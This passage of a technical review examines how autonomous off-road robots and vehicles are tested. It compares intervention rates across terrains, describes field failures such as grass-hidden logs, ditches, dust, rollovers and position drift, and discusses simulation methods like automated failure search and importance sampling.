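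The team accepted a solution only after it had worked repeatedly, both in the same place and in different places. They then kept what had worked, because any replacement would have had to pass equally strict tests. Biggie and colleagues believe they made fewer changes to hardware and software between the preliminary runs and the final run than any other team, although during the competition they did adjust how the system reported phones.

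In the hour-long final run, two wheeled robots and two legged ones found 18 of the 40 objects, and the team came third. The supervisor took remote control five times, apart from launching the robots:

- Four minutes spent steering a legged robot through a narrow cave passage led to two points.
- Ten minutes spent driving the other legged robot through fog led to six points.
- Two short takeovers kept the wheeled robots from leaving the course, which Biggie and colleagues call an abundance of caution.
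- An attempt to drive a legged robot down some stairs failed because the radio link kept dropping out.

The robots drove themselves for most of the hour, but without two of the five human interventions, the team would have scored 10 points instead of 18.

Two of the four robots were lost. One of the wheeled robots had a hardware failure after about 37 minutes, and three minutes later a legged robot slipped on a slick rock, fell over and lost track of its position. Biggie and colleagues write that their testing had eliminated all significant errors except the "Poisson distributed fatal error", which ends a robot's mission and is hard to predict.

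The four robots had two fatal errors in about three hours of combined time on the course, or roughly one every 90 minutes. If these errors follow a Poisson process, a robot would have about even odds of lasting an hour at that rate. With only two failures, the estimate is uncertain, ranging from one every 25 minutes to one every 12 hours. The number of fatal errors in the 13 rehearsals would give a much better estimate and show whether the team was unlucky or the course was harder than anything it had practised on.

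The kind of failure was easier to explain than its timing. The team had discovered late in the design that vibration could damage the wheeled robots' computers, and its inspection after the event again pointed to vibration. The team suggested isolating the computers better and giving the robots a way to right themselves after a fall. Both are ordinary fixes, but the rehearsals had not led the team to make them in time.

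### Distance between interventions by terrain

*Demonstrating HOUND* (2023) reports three rollovers in about 50 kilometres of driving by a small-scale off-road car. It counts a rollover when the car tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees, while still moving. The count does not include the times someone had to free the car from a bush.

The table puts these results beside the San Diego mail cart and the 2025 California road tests:

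| Ground and vehicle | Distance | What counted | Mean distance between events | Mean time between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California public roads: Nuro, Waymo and Zoox cars | 7.6 million km | Disengagements, as each company interpreted the rule | 1,040 to 98,000 km | Over 30 hours at 30 km/h |
| University campus: mail cart | 89.9 km | Interventions | 380 m | 105 s |
| Trails and rough ground: all-terrain vehicle | 1.5 km per method | Imminent danger, or a route that required doubling back | 94 to 750 m | 32 to 163 s |
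| Forest, mostly with little undergrowth: legged robot | 3.4 km | Any override, merged within 10 seconds | 71 m | 163 s |
| Forest with undergrowth 50 cm tall: legged robot | 0.8 km | Same | 31 m | 88 s |
| Off-road: RACER's first-phase target | Target only | Interventions | 2 km | 400 s |
| Off-road: RACER's second-phase target | Target only | Interventions | 10 km | 21 minutes |
| Uneven ground: HOUND small car | 50 km | Rollovers only | 17 km | 2 hours |

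Even the least reliable of the three road companies drove more than a thousand times as far between events as the best method in the July experiments. The difference in terrain does not explain the whole gap.

### How much of the gap comes from the ground

Early autonomous road cars, which had not yet had years of development, are a fairer comparison than today's robotaxis, and their results were much closer to the off-road figures. The cars in Mercedes-Benz's and GM Cruise's first California reports went about 3 kilometres between disengagements, only about 4 to 100 times as far as the vehicles in the forest and the July experiments.

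The campus cart also suggests that a project's stage of development can matter as much as the ground. Like the July experiments, it was a university project with a modest budget, and its 380 metres between interventions falls within their range of 94 to 750. The cart had mapped routes and paved surfaces, yet it did no better than the best software on rough ground. On the July courses, changing only the software made an eightfold difference. Those courses were short and the rules differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the two environments are equally hard.

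Off-road teams have also driven very little. The three RACER experiments in the table add up to less than 800 kilometres, while Waymo reported more than five million kilometres of California testing in 2025 alone. The RACER teams drove elsewhere between experiments, but hardly enough to close that gap. DARPA cited the road industry's millions of hours of driving when explaining why off-road software lagged.

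Money affects how often a team can test and how quickly it can return to the field after a breakdown. *AlphaTruck* (2026), a paper on a one-fifth-scale vehicle that drives itself at 6 to 10 metres per second, found that off-road reliability depended on processing delays, overheating computers, safety hardware and ease of repair as well as on algorithms. A research group may lose a day's testing to any of these problems because it lacks the engineers that a well-funded road-vehicle company has for each.

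Speed affects the distance between interventions in two ways. A faster vehicle has less time to recognise a ditch, so RACER's speed targets made its intervention targets harder to meet. It also covers more ground between interventions if it needs help as many times per hour as a slower one. The legged robot walked at about 0.6 metres per second and went 57 metres between interventions, while the cart went 380. But the robot went longer without help, at 137 seconds between interventions compared with the cart's 105.

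Differences in what counts as a takeover could account for another several-fold difference. In Team MARBLE's final run, leaving out the two precautionary takeovers would cut the count from five to three. In the forest, counting each difficult spot only once could cut the count by more. California's companies, by contrast, could leave out takeovers they judged unnecessary for safety.

Terrain still matters, probably a good deal. In the forest trials, the distance between interventions was more than twice as long in the other four campaigns as in the June campaign, which took place in undergrowth. Moving from a marked road to a forest is a bigger change than that. For projects at a similar stage, the distance between interventions could be roughly ten times as long on roads as off-road, but the evidence would also fit four times or fifty.

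Terrain also affects how fast a team can improve its vehicle. DARPA lists soft soils, hundreds of classes of obstacle and poor maps among the difficulties of off-road driving, and a fix for one place may not help much in the next. Some of the gap that looks like a lack of test miles may therefore arise because developers learn less from each mile on such terrain.

### One release on both kinds of ground

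No published trial seems to have run the same software version on both a marked road and rough terrain, though that would be the cleanest way to measure the effect of the ground.

*Challenges to Autonomous Navigation in Complex Urban Terrain*, by Gray, Karlsen and colleagues, describes an Army experiment of November 2011 with 109 runs over 98 kilometres of paved and gravel roads in a mock town in North Carolina. Mannequins on winches stood in for pedestrians. Observers noted every time the safety driver, who followed in another vehicle, had to take control. The paper doesn't total these interventions or separate those on gravel from those on pavement. The team also switched perception algorithms on and off between runs.

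The Army experiment shows why such a trial should also record speed. People driving the vehicle by remote control finished the course 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the software, which the developers had programmed to slow down when uncertain. If software slowed down more on gravel than on pavement, the number of interventions per kilometre might hardly change, and only the time taken would show the effect of the rougher surface.

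Gray and colleagues doubt that even 10,000 experiments would establish a safety level for a broad range of environments. This is reasonable for rare accidents, but comparing intervention rates on two surfaces would take far fewer experiments.

A NATO research group has designed a suitable course, which Jayakumar presents in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*. Its 35 segments include gravel and dirt roads, tall grass, soft soil, rocks and ditches. The group has assembled one set of driving software for the whole mission and lists interventions among its 220 measures. It was still working on a simulated version, and vehicle trials were a possible next step. Adding a paved segment with lane markings would complete the comparison.

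The comparison would not need much driving. Suppose a vehicle averages 1 kilometre between interventions on a road and a third of a kilometre on rough ground. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need to drive about 7.5 kilometres on each surface, enough for about 30 interventions in total. If interventions came in clusters of three, as they might in a forest, the distance would rise to about 22 kilometres on each surface, which would take a little over two hours at 10 kilometres per hour.

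## What goes wrong in unstructured terrain

Intervention counts show how often an off-road vehicle needs help, but not why. The cause matters because some faults occur on nearly every run, while others may not appear in months of testing.

### Robots that broke down

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida collected failure records for ground robots in the field, mainly search-and-rescue and military machines. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered two years of use, and *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the period to three years. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies, including one of the rescue robots at the World Trade Center.

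| Study | Robots | Mean time between failures | Time available for work | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 13 robots of seven models | 8 hours | Under 50% | Platform 42%, control system 29% |
| 2004 | 15 robots of seven models | 24 hours | 54% | Control system 32%, then the mechanical platform |
| 2005 | 15 models | 6 to 20 hours | Not given | Effectors (moving parts such as tracks and arms) 50% in one study, control system 54% in another |

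The rise in average time between failures from 8 to 24 hours may not mean much. Carlson and colleagues found that the times varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures well. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) adds that the 6-to-20-hour range depends on what counts as a failure. Repairs were also slow. A robot that runs for 24 hours between failures and is available 54% of the time spends about 20 hours out of service after each failure.

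People drove most of these machines by remote control. One common cause of failure was too little bandwidth for video, which is a problem only when a remote operator needs the video. The operator also judged the ground and chose the route, so the figures leave out most of the mistakes that autonomous software makes. They still suggest a limit on what better software could achieve on the same hardware.

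The legged robot in the forest trials was far from that limit, needing help every 137 seconds on average. If it had also broken down once every eight hours, breakdowns would have made up only about one in 200 of its interventions. But most of the interventions were brief, while a breakdown can take up a day.

Vehicles can be reliable on rough ground. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) points out that NASA's planetary rovers were very reliable, though at very high cost. Carlson found that the makers of ordinary field robots had designed and tested the chassis and effectors for a narrow range of conditions.

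### Failures with several causes

Studies of failure often look for a single chain of cause and effect. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, a 2026 taxonomy of robot failures, argue that a failure usually depends on several conditions at once. They classify each one in three ways:

- The cause is hardware, software, the environment or human error.
- The condition is the state of the robot or its surroundings that goes with the failure, and whether the failure is constant or intermittent.
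- The effect is an aborted mission, a departure from the plan, or a gradual loss of condition that has not yet changed the robot's behaviour.

For example, one robot carried a methane sensor that stuck out and created uneven drag. Above 0.6 metres per second, the drag made the robot wander off its planned lines, though neither the sensor nor the speed would have caused this alone. The robot still completed its survey, and the operators limited its speed on later missions.

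That robot was Sentry, an underwater vehicle, and all of Thierauf and Scheutz's data come from its dives. They used two AI language models to sort the dive reports, then settled the cases where the results differed. Of 445 dives, 192 had at least one failure, but only 24 ended early. Over about 5,400 hours, there was an average of one aborted dive every 225 hours and at least one failure every 28. Hardware was the most common cause, but no cause accounted for a majority.

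The share of failures from each cause is probably different on land, since Sentry operates underwater and doesn't have to drive over terrain. The distinction between a failure and a failed mission still applies. A vehicle that can recover from most of its failures may be useful even if it has many of them.

### Where road software's assumptions break

Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, adapted Autoware, an open-source driving system built mainly for public roads, to a large dump truck. They went through the software module by module and listed what no longer held on a construction site:

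| Part of the system | On a road | On a construction site |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Lanes and buildings stay where they are | Digging and grading keep changing the ground |
| Localisation | Many distinct features to match with the map | Few features, and slopes that make height and tilt matter |
| Perception | Cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians | Rocks, earth banks, cones, diggers and unmarked drivable ground |
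| Planning | Fixed roads and traffic rules | Loading and dumping areas that move |
| Control | Fairly predictable steering and braking | Wheel slip, steep slopes and changing loads |

Sensor calibration is another weak point. Large trucks often travel to a site in pieces, and workers may remove or move the sensors when they take a truck apart. The software then needs the sensors' new positions, but the usual calibration methods assume flat ground and overlapping sensor views. A reassembled truck could therefore run the same frozen software release as the truck that passed the tests, yet perceive its surroundings differently.

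### Grass as an obstacle

Road software can usually treat anything that sticks up from the surface as an obstacle. Autoware's standard filter separates laser returns into ground and objects by comparing their slope and height with fixed thresholds. On uneven terrain, Otsuki and colleagues found that one setting classified bumps as obstacles, while another classified small rocks as ground. A newer filter did better, but it also classified vegetation as an object, so the software still had to determine whether the truck could drive through it.

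An obstacle's height or depth alone doesn't determine whether a vehicle should drive over it. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a truck that can cross a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. The truck's load and speed also matter.

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that weeds in an orchard row appeared as obstacles in the laser data and hid the trunks and posts that the robot used to navigate. This could make the robot stop even though it was safe to go on.

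Testing exposes this fault quickly, because the vehicle may stop every time it reaches tall weeds. Repairing it is riskier, because a vehicle that ignores vegetation stops less often but may also drive into whatever the vegetation hides. If one crossing in 200 meets a hidden rock, a team that makes 100 crossings after the repair has a 61% chance of never finding one. The team would then record fewer interventions even though the vehicle had become more likely to damage itself.

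### How a hidden log stranded a robot

Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*, recorded such a failure in detail. Their robot has four flippers, which are short tracks that pivot up and down to help it climb. The software used lidar to build an elevation map, a grid of ground heights, and set the flippers to suit the terrain. The robot then met a log in tall grass:

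1. The laser pulses bounced off the grass and did not reach the log.
2. The mapping software recorded the top of the grass as the ground. The log was missing from the map, but it had left a gap in the grass.
3. The flipper controller treated the gap as a drop and lowered the front flippers to climb down.
4. The flippers slid under the log, and the robot got stuck.

No part had broken. The lidar had measured the grass correctly, and the response would have been sensible at a real drop. The failure required a combination of the grass, the log, a map that recorded grass as ground and a controller that relied on the map. In Thierauf and Scheutz's terms, the cause was environmental and the effect would have been an aborted mission.

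In ten crossings of a wooden pallet, this controller had scored highest of all the autonomous controllers that used the robot's own sensors. Those tests did not reveal its problem with the log, and a hundred more crossings of the pallet would not have either.

Číhala and colleagues' own controller crossed the log. It uses no map. It keeps the body level, and pushes the flippers down when the robot has stopped moving despite a command to drive. This was only one demonstration, and the team had written its own version of the rival controller. Because the new method has no view of the terrain ahead, it can raise the body only once the obstacle is underneath.

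### Ditches and blind spots

A road surface normally continues beyond the point where the sensors last detected it. Off-road, the ground may drop into a ditch, and the edge blocks the sensors' view of the bottom.

Suppose a lidar sits 2 metres above the ground and the vehicle is 20 metres from a ditch 1 metre wide. The lowest beam that clears the near edge drops by 2 metres for every 20 metres it travels, so it hits the far wall at this depth below the rim:

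1 m × (2 ÷ 20) = 0.1 m

The lidar detects only the top 10 centimetres of the far wall, whether the ditch is 20 centimetres deep or 2 metres. At 5 metres it would detect 40 centimetres, but that may be too late to stop. A vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 17.5 metres to stop.

Researchers have long worked on this problem. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) cites a 2007 method that looks for possible ditches in areas the sensors cannot see. *STEP* (2023) describes navigation software from the Subterranean Challenge that checks whether the robot has seen each patch of ground clearly from enough different positions. This reduces the chance of driving into an unseen hole, but a vehicle that treats every hidden patch as a possible hole may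 stop at every bump. The robot at the log made that kind of mistake when it prepared for a drop that was not there.

A vehicle's own design can also create blind spots. *TRAIL*, the system in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), needed eight interventions on a long route. Two involved small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars of the sensor mount. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) also reports blind spots, along with trouble detecting obstacles no larger than the sensor noise.

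Testers can find these faults much faster with deliberate tests than by driving around at random, which reveals a fault only when an obstacle happens to be in exactly the place that triggers it. They can dig a trench, or move a post around a parked vehicle and check where it disappears from the sensor data.

### Water, mud and dust

In ordinary weather, developers of road software can assume that the air ahead is clear and that any visible surface is solid. Waymo's flood recall shows what can happen when water covers a road. Off-road vehicles also encounter mud and dust, sometimes all day.

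A laser pulse can produce more than one echo. In thick dust, the strongest echo may come from the dust cloud, which fills the sensor data and hides what is behind it. Otsuki and colleagues got a better view by having the lidar report the last echo instead. They then removed weak echoes from points above the ground, since dust reflects little light. Different lidar models report echo strength on different scales, so each needed its own threshold. A team that replaced a broken lidar with another model would have to set a new threshold and test the filter again.

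*STEP* instead treats weak echoes as a sign of mud or water that the robot should avoid. In Otsuki and colleagues' trial, ground seen through dust also returned weak echoes. A vehicle that used both methods could therefore mistake such ground for mud.

*Demonstrating HOUND*, which describes a small off-road car, reports that dust from a vehicle in front could produce false depth readings or none at all. A team that tests one vehicle at a time would not discover this problem, however far it drove. The problem might first appear when the vehicles had to travel in a convoy.

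### Losing track of position

Vehicles can lose satellite signals under trees or in ravines. Otsuki and colleagues note that reception is generally reliable on open construction sites, while tall buildings and tunnels can block it in cities. A car that loses the signal in a city can match its surroundings to a detailed map, but a forest may have no such map, and its trees look similar. *MAMMOTH* (2026) suggests that a lack of distinct features explains why its off-road navigation system often failed to reach its goal.

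Without satellites or a map, the vehicle has to estimate its position by adding up its own movements, a method called odometry. Small errors accumulate, so an estimate that drifts by 1% is off by 10 centimetres after 10 metres and by 10 metres after a kilometre. Wheel slip adds to the error, because a spinning wheel records distance that the vehicle has not covered.

Drift also affects the map of nearby ground. A robot usually can't see the terrain under its body, so it has to remember what it saw on the approach and shift that part of the map as it moves. If it misjudges its movement, it sets its flippers for ground that is somewhere else. In simulation, Číhala and colleagues tested each controller with a perfect map and then with one built from the robot's sensors. One learned controller never got stuck with the perfect map but needed freeing for 7.5% of the distance over the obstacles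 with the sensor map.

On a real pallet, the peak error in the map was five times higher than in simulation. That probably understates the problem, because the researchers reset the mapping software before each obstacle. Many test programmes consist of short runs with a restart between them, which hides drift. One uninterrupted run of ten kilometres would reveal more about drift than 100 runs of 100 metres.

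### Slip, sinking and rollover

Paved roads support a vehicle's weight and give its tyres fairly predictable grip. Five of the eight interventions in *TRAIL* happened because the wheels slipped on wet ground. The vehicle slipped even when the software drove cautiously, because its standard tyres could not grip. *TRAIL* suggests different tyres and more training data from wet ground. Retraining alone might teach the vehicle to avoid wet ground but could not give it more grip. Testing is unlikely to expose this fault unless it rains.

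Sinking into soft ground is hard to foresee because cameras and lidar measure the surface, not the strength of the soil below. A crust of dried mud can have the same shape and colour as firm earth. The only direct test is to put weight on the ground, which may leave the vehicle stuck.

A vehicle rolls over when the sideways acceleration in a turn becomes too large compared with the acceleration that presses it onto the ground:

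sideways acceleration ÷ downward acceleration > track width ÷ (2 × height of the centre of mass)

For the HOUND car, the right-hand side is about 0.9. On flat ground the downward acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared, so the car can turn with a sideways acceleration of up to about 8.8. When it drives over a bump, the wheels press less hard on the ground and the limit falls. Just before the car's rollovers under autonomous control, its downward acceleration had dropped to 3.3. That lowers the limit to about 3, so a turn that is safe on flat ground can tip the car over.

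The car's rollover-prevention system assumed that the wheels stayed on the ground. The car rolled over three times, twice in about 12 kilometres of autonomous driving and once in about 38 kilometres of manual driving. If the rollover rate per kilometre were the same in both modes, at least two of the three rollovers would still happen during autonomous driving about 15% of the time.

*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar fault. Its simpler vehicle model did not account for vertical motion. In one of 24 trials with that model, the vehicle crossed a ridge at 5 metres per second, left its path and hit an obstacle. A fuller model had no failures in 24 trials. The explanation for the failure is convincing, but a difference of one failure is too small to show that the fuller model is more reliable.

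Repeated driving can reveal the risk of a rollover, but only at speeds close to the rollover limit, where each failure may wreck the vehicle. *AlphaTruck*, the paper on the one-fifth-scale truck, reports that one rollover broke exposed sensors before the team fitted a roll cage. A full-size vehicle costs far more to repair, so its team has good reason to avoid the speeds at which it would learn most. The limit also changes with the load, because a full dump truck has a different centre of mass from an empty one.

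### Dead ends

A road map shows which streets connect, but in open country a vehicle may have to find out by driving which routes do. The planner in AlphaTruck looks two seconds ahead, which is 20 metres at its top speed. The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) plans with a map 15 metres square, centred on itself, which covers only about 7.5 metres ahead. Neither system could detect from its local map that a gap between two hedges closes 50 metres further on.

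In DARPA's 2004 desert race, Caltech's vehicle left the course after 1.3 miles and went through a fence. *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004) reports that it tried to return to the road but could not get through the fence again. Another vehicle drove into an embankment and got stuck. A human driver would probably have reversed and looked for another way round.

Dead ends are easy to find on a fixed course because they tend to trap the vehicle on every run. If the team responds by adding a waypoint that leads the vehicle around the dead end, later runs will go better, but the software will be no better at avoiding dead ends anywhere else. A new course each week would be a better test.

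### Lost communications

Robotaxis normally drive where there is a mobile network, so they can call a remote assistant. Carlson and Murphy listed limited radio range among the common causes of failure in their robots, which could do little without an operator. An autonomous vehicle can keep driving without a radio link if all its software runs on board, but most test vehicles still need one for the emergency stop.

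AlphaTruck cuts power to the motor as soon as this link drops. This is sensible for a fast machine near people, but it means a radio fault can strand a truck even when its driving software is working.

Because of how teams run field trials, they often don't learn what happens when a hill comes between the vehicle and its operator. In the forest trials, for example, the safety operator stayed close to the robot, and a team could drive that way for months without encountering the problem.

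### Heat, vibration and power

On hot days, AlphaTruck's graphics processor slowed down to avoid overheating, so its learned software took longer to process each image and the truck failed to navigate properly. At 10 metres per second, the truck travels another metre before responding for every extra tenth of a second of delay. In one deployment, heat also shut down the truck's network router and cut the communication link, which anyone looking only at the result would have recorded as a communication failure.

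Recording and display tools used in testing can also interfere with the vehicle. The AlphaTruck team found that recording all the data on board overloaded the computer and made sensor drivers fail. Live displays slowed the driving software, so the team turned them off during runs. A vehicle may therefore behave differently in testing than in service, when it isn't recording all its data.

Vibration and impacts can cause damage whose effects appear much later. In DARPA's 2005 race, Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander was doing well until its engine lost power, and Stanford's vehicle beat it by 11 minutes. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports the likely explanation, found 12 years later. Pressing on a small fuel-injection controller made the engine lose power or fail, and an earlier rollover may have damaged the part.

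Heat and vibration faults build up over time, so long tests in realistic weather expose them better than short runs on a cool morning. Replacing a part also resets some of the wear, so a team that repairs its vehicle every evening may never see how it would perform on the fifth day of a mission.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

The AlphaTruck team spent much of its development effort diagnosing failed runs instead of improving the driving algorithms. A truck that hits a tree may have failed to recognise it, but it may also have lost track of its position or responded late because it was hot. The team records voltage, current, motor speed, temperature and the quality of the radio link, and uses several comparisons to narrow down the cause:

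| What the records show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor data or a low update rate | Sensor, its driver or an overloaded computer |
| High temperature and slow processing | Heat |
| A drop in voltage or radio quality | Power or communication |
| The estimated route departs from the satellite position | Localisation |
| The truck moved differently from the software's prediction | Model of the vehicle's motion |

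To check the motion model, the team replays the log and compares the predicted path with the one the truck took. If the paths differ, engineers adjust a simple model's settings or retrain a learned one. If all these checks find no fault, the most likely causes are perception and planning.

It makes sense to do the physical checks first because they are quick and a wrong diagnosis wastes work. If a team blames the perception network for a crash that heat caused, and retrains the network, the fault remains and the team has a new release to test. The truck may then pass its next trial only because the day is cool, which would make the retraining appear to have worked.

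A vehicle can do some of this checking while it drives. In *Alice*, Rasmussen, Stewart and colleagues describe Caltech's entry in the 2005 race, which had software to manage failures of single components and of the whole system. Such software helps with faults the designers expected, but it would not have helped the robot at the log, where every component was working.

### Perception on unfamiliar ground

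Learned perception should get less accurate on terrain unlike its training data, but clean measurements of the drop are hard to find because most published trials change something besides the terrain. The ideal experiment would train a network on one kind of terrain and measure its accuracy on another without retraining it.

Marsal, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack*, come fairly close in simulation. They sent a robot to goals 10, 20 and 30 metres away over three kinds of ground, with the same settings throughout. One version measured distance with lidar, and the other estimated it from camera images with a learned network that had no extra training for the task. The table combines their results for the three distances:

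| Simulated ground | Goals reached with lidar | Goals reached with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with cubes as obstacles | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Flat, with trees and rocks | 22 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Slopes and tall grass added | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Success fell by almost half when the researchers added slopes and grass. The learned network is probably not the main reason, because the lidar version did not use it and its success fell just as much. Both versions used the same filter to separate ground from objects, and both treated anything taller than 30 centimetres as an obstacle. That rule would have marked the tall grass as blocked, although the robot could have driven through it. In real trials, where the team placed obstacles on mostly flat ground, both versions reached the goal in all nine runs.

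Darkness can be as disruptive as new terrain. In the *MAMMOTH* trials, rival systems that used only ordinary cameras could not operate at night, but *MAMMOTH*, which combined several kinds of sensor, could. Direct sunlight also causes trouble, and the AlphaTruck team had to reduce its camera's contrast in glare and increase it under cloud. A perception network could therefore perform differently on the same trail an hour later.

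Some detection failures are predictable without an experiment. Otsuki and colleagues describe a standard Autoware detector that recognises cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It has no category for rocks or earth banks, so its accuracy on them is zero, however well it performs in a city.

The bicycle robot's designers expected their network to have trouble with new places, so they kept a large, general-purpose image network fixed and retrained only a small part of the system for each environment, using a handful of labelled images. Adapting the robot this way takes little work, but each retrained version still needs its own tests. The software also estimates how closely each part of an image resembles its training data and gives less weight to unfamiliar parts.

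More off-road training data would help only if it came from vehicles similar to the one being automated. Otsuki and colleagues point out that most public off-road datasets come from small robots or passenger-sized vehicles. A dump truck's sensors sit much higher, see further and have different blind spots, so a network trained on those datasets could struggle even in the same terrain.

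## Simulation and scenario tests as a substitute for distance

In a simulator, a team can drive its vehicle at a thousand trenches of different widths overnight without digging or wrecking anything. Developers use simulation in three ways to learn more from less driving. They replay chosen scenarios, search automatically for scenarios in which the vehicle fails, and simulate rare hazards far more often than a vehicle would meet them, then reweight the results to correct for the added frequency. Only the third method produces a failure rate, and the reweighting depends on field data.

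### Replaying a scenario

In one scenario, a vehicle might meet a stopped school bus at dusk. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish a logical scenario, which gives each quantity a range (the bus is 20 to 60 metres ahead), from a concrete one, which fixes every value (the bus is 35 metres ahead). Replay suits regression testing because engineers can test every new release against exactly the same bus.

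Recorded sensor data is not enough to test new software that drives differently from the old release. If the old release stopped at a fallen tree and the new one steers round it, the recording contains no sensor data from the new path. *Verti-Bench* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that researchers can score off-road perception against stored data but not off-road driving. A simulator has to compute how the world responds to each new action. On a street, this is mostly how other drivers react, and off-road it is how the ground responds to the vehicle.

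Passing a set of chosen scenarios doesn't establish a failure rate, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of what the vehicle will meet. If a release passed 500 scenarios, that would support a claim of at most one failure per 167, with 95% confidence, only if the 500 had been sampled at random.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can replay only the scenarios they have thought of. To look for others, a team from the University of Michigan, the US Army and an engineering firm used a genetic algorithm, described in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm starts with random test cases, scores them, then combines and alters the best to make the next generation. Each case sets 23 values, including the start and target positions, the place and size of an obstacle, and which messages inside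 the software to drop or falsify.

Each run ends in success, which scores zero, or in one of four faults. A software crash scores 1.0, a collision 0.9, a vehicle that stops moving 0.8 and a run that exceeds the time limit 0.6. The scoring also favours cases unlike those already tried and an even mix of faults, because a search for severity alone might return 20 versions of the same crash.

The search ran 300 cases, 20 in each of 15 generations. Many of the random cases in the first generation ended in success, but none in the last did. The demonstration used a small simulator adapted from a tutorial program, so it shows that the search works but not how a real vehicle would perform.

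*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, 2026) applied the method to driving software called the Robotics Technology Kernel in an Army-related simulation. A simulated vehicle followed a leader while the search interfered with its GPS. In the final generation, a position error of 1.1 metres that grew by 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause a failure. At that rate, the error reaches about 4 metres after half a minute. The search found many more failing conditions than random interference did.

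The algorithm selects cases for failure, so the vehicle doesn't necessarily fail often just because every run in the last generation fails. To turn the GPS result into a failure rate, the Army would have to measure how often its receivers drift that fast, and for how long. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the software has no faults.

### Making a rare hazard common

Reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling, is the correction that Li and colleagues use for a known change of conditions. Here it applies to simulated runs:

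weight = how often such a run occurs in reality ÷ how often it occurs in the simulation

Suppose a vehicle meets a certain hazard once in 10,000 runs, and the testers include it in half of their 1,000 simulated runs:

| | Runs with the hazard | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share in reality | 1/10,000 | 9,999/10,000 |
| Share in the simulation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight of each run | 1/5,000 | about 2 |
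| Simulated runs | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |

estimated failure rate = (100 × 1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 50,000 runs

Without reweighting, a team would need about five million runs to expect 100 failures at that rate.

However, this estimate is reliable only for failures that the hazard causes. One failure among the ordinary runs would have raised it a hundredfold, because each of those runs has 10,000 times the weight of a run with the hazard. Ordinary driving still needs its own test, because 500 ordinary runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, 300 times the estimate.

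The result also depends directly on the figure of one in 10,000 runs for how often the vehicle meets the hazard. If the vehicle meets it once in 2,000 runs instead, the true failure rate is one in 10,000, five times the estimate. Running more simulations can't reveal the mistake, because every simulated failure has the same wrong weight.

Suppose the figure came from a log in which the hazard appeared four times in 40,000 runs. By chance alone, the true frequency could be anywhere from one in 37,000 to one in 3,900, so the failure rate could be from about one in 180,000 to one in 20,000. To measure the frequency to within 20%, the team would need about 96 encounters, or nearly a million runs. This is still easier than counting failures, because people can collect the data by driving ordinary vehicles fitted with sensors.

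Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, warn that testers who treat estimated frequencies as exact will probably report too narrow a margin of error. They propose resampling the field data many times, each time recalculating the frequencies and reweighting the same simulated runs, so no extra simulation is needed. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on the field data. But resampling works poorly with little data. In one check of the simplest version, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with 10 observations and 94% with 100.

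Simulation can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used records of real driving to model human drivers who cut in front of an automated car. They found as many challenging situations in 1,000 simulated miles as in 2 million to 20 million real miles. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) studied problems with many uncertain quantities, including a traffic-sign classifier, and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The savings will probably be smaller off-road, because a few variables, such as distance and closing speed, describe a cut-in fairly well, while tall grass on a wet slope takes many more.

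### Whether chosen scenarios find more faults than miles

Testers also choose scenarios simply to find faults and repair them. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues compare this with random driving for a vehicle that has one fault, assuming that a repair always works and does no harm. If a share q of everything the vehicle meets triggers the fault, the chance of missing it in t random scenarios is:

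(1 − q)^t

Suppose the testers instead spread their t tests evenly over n kinds of scenario, and the fault occurs in a fraction d of one kind. They miss it with probability:

(1 − d)^(t ÷ n)

Take 10,000 tests, 100 kinds of scenario and a fault that occurs in 1% of ditch crossings:

| Ditch crossings as a share of real driving | Random driving misses the fault | Evenly spread scenario tests miss it |
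|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 37% |

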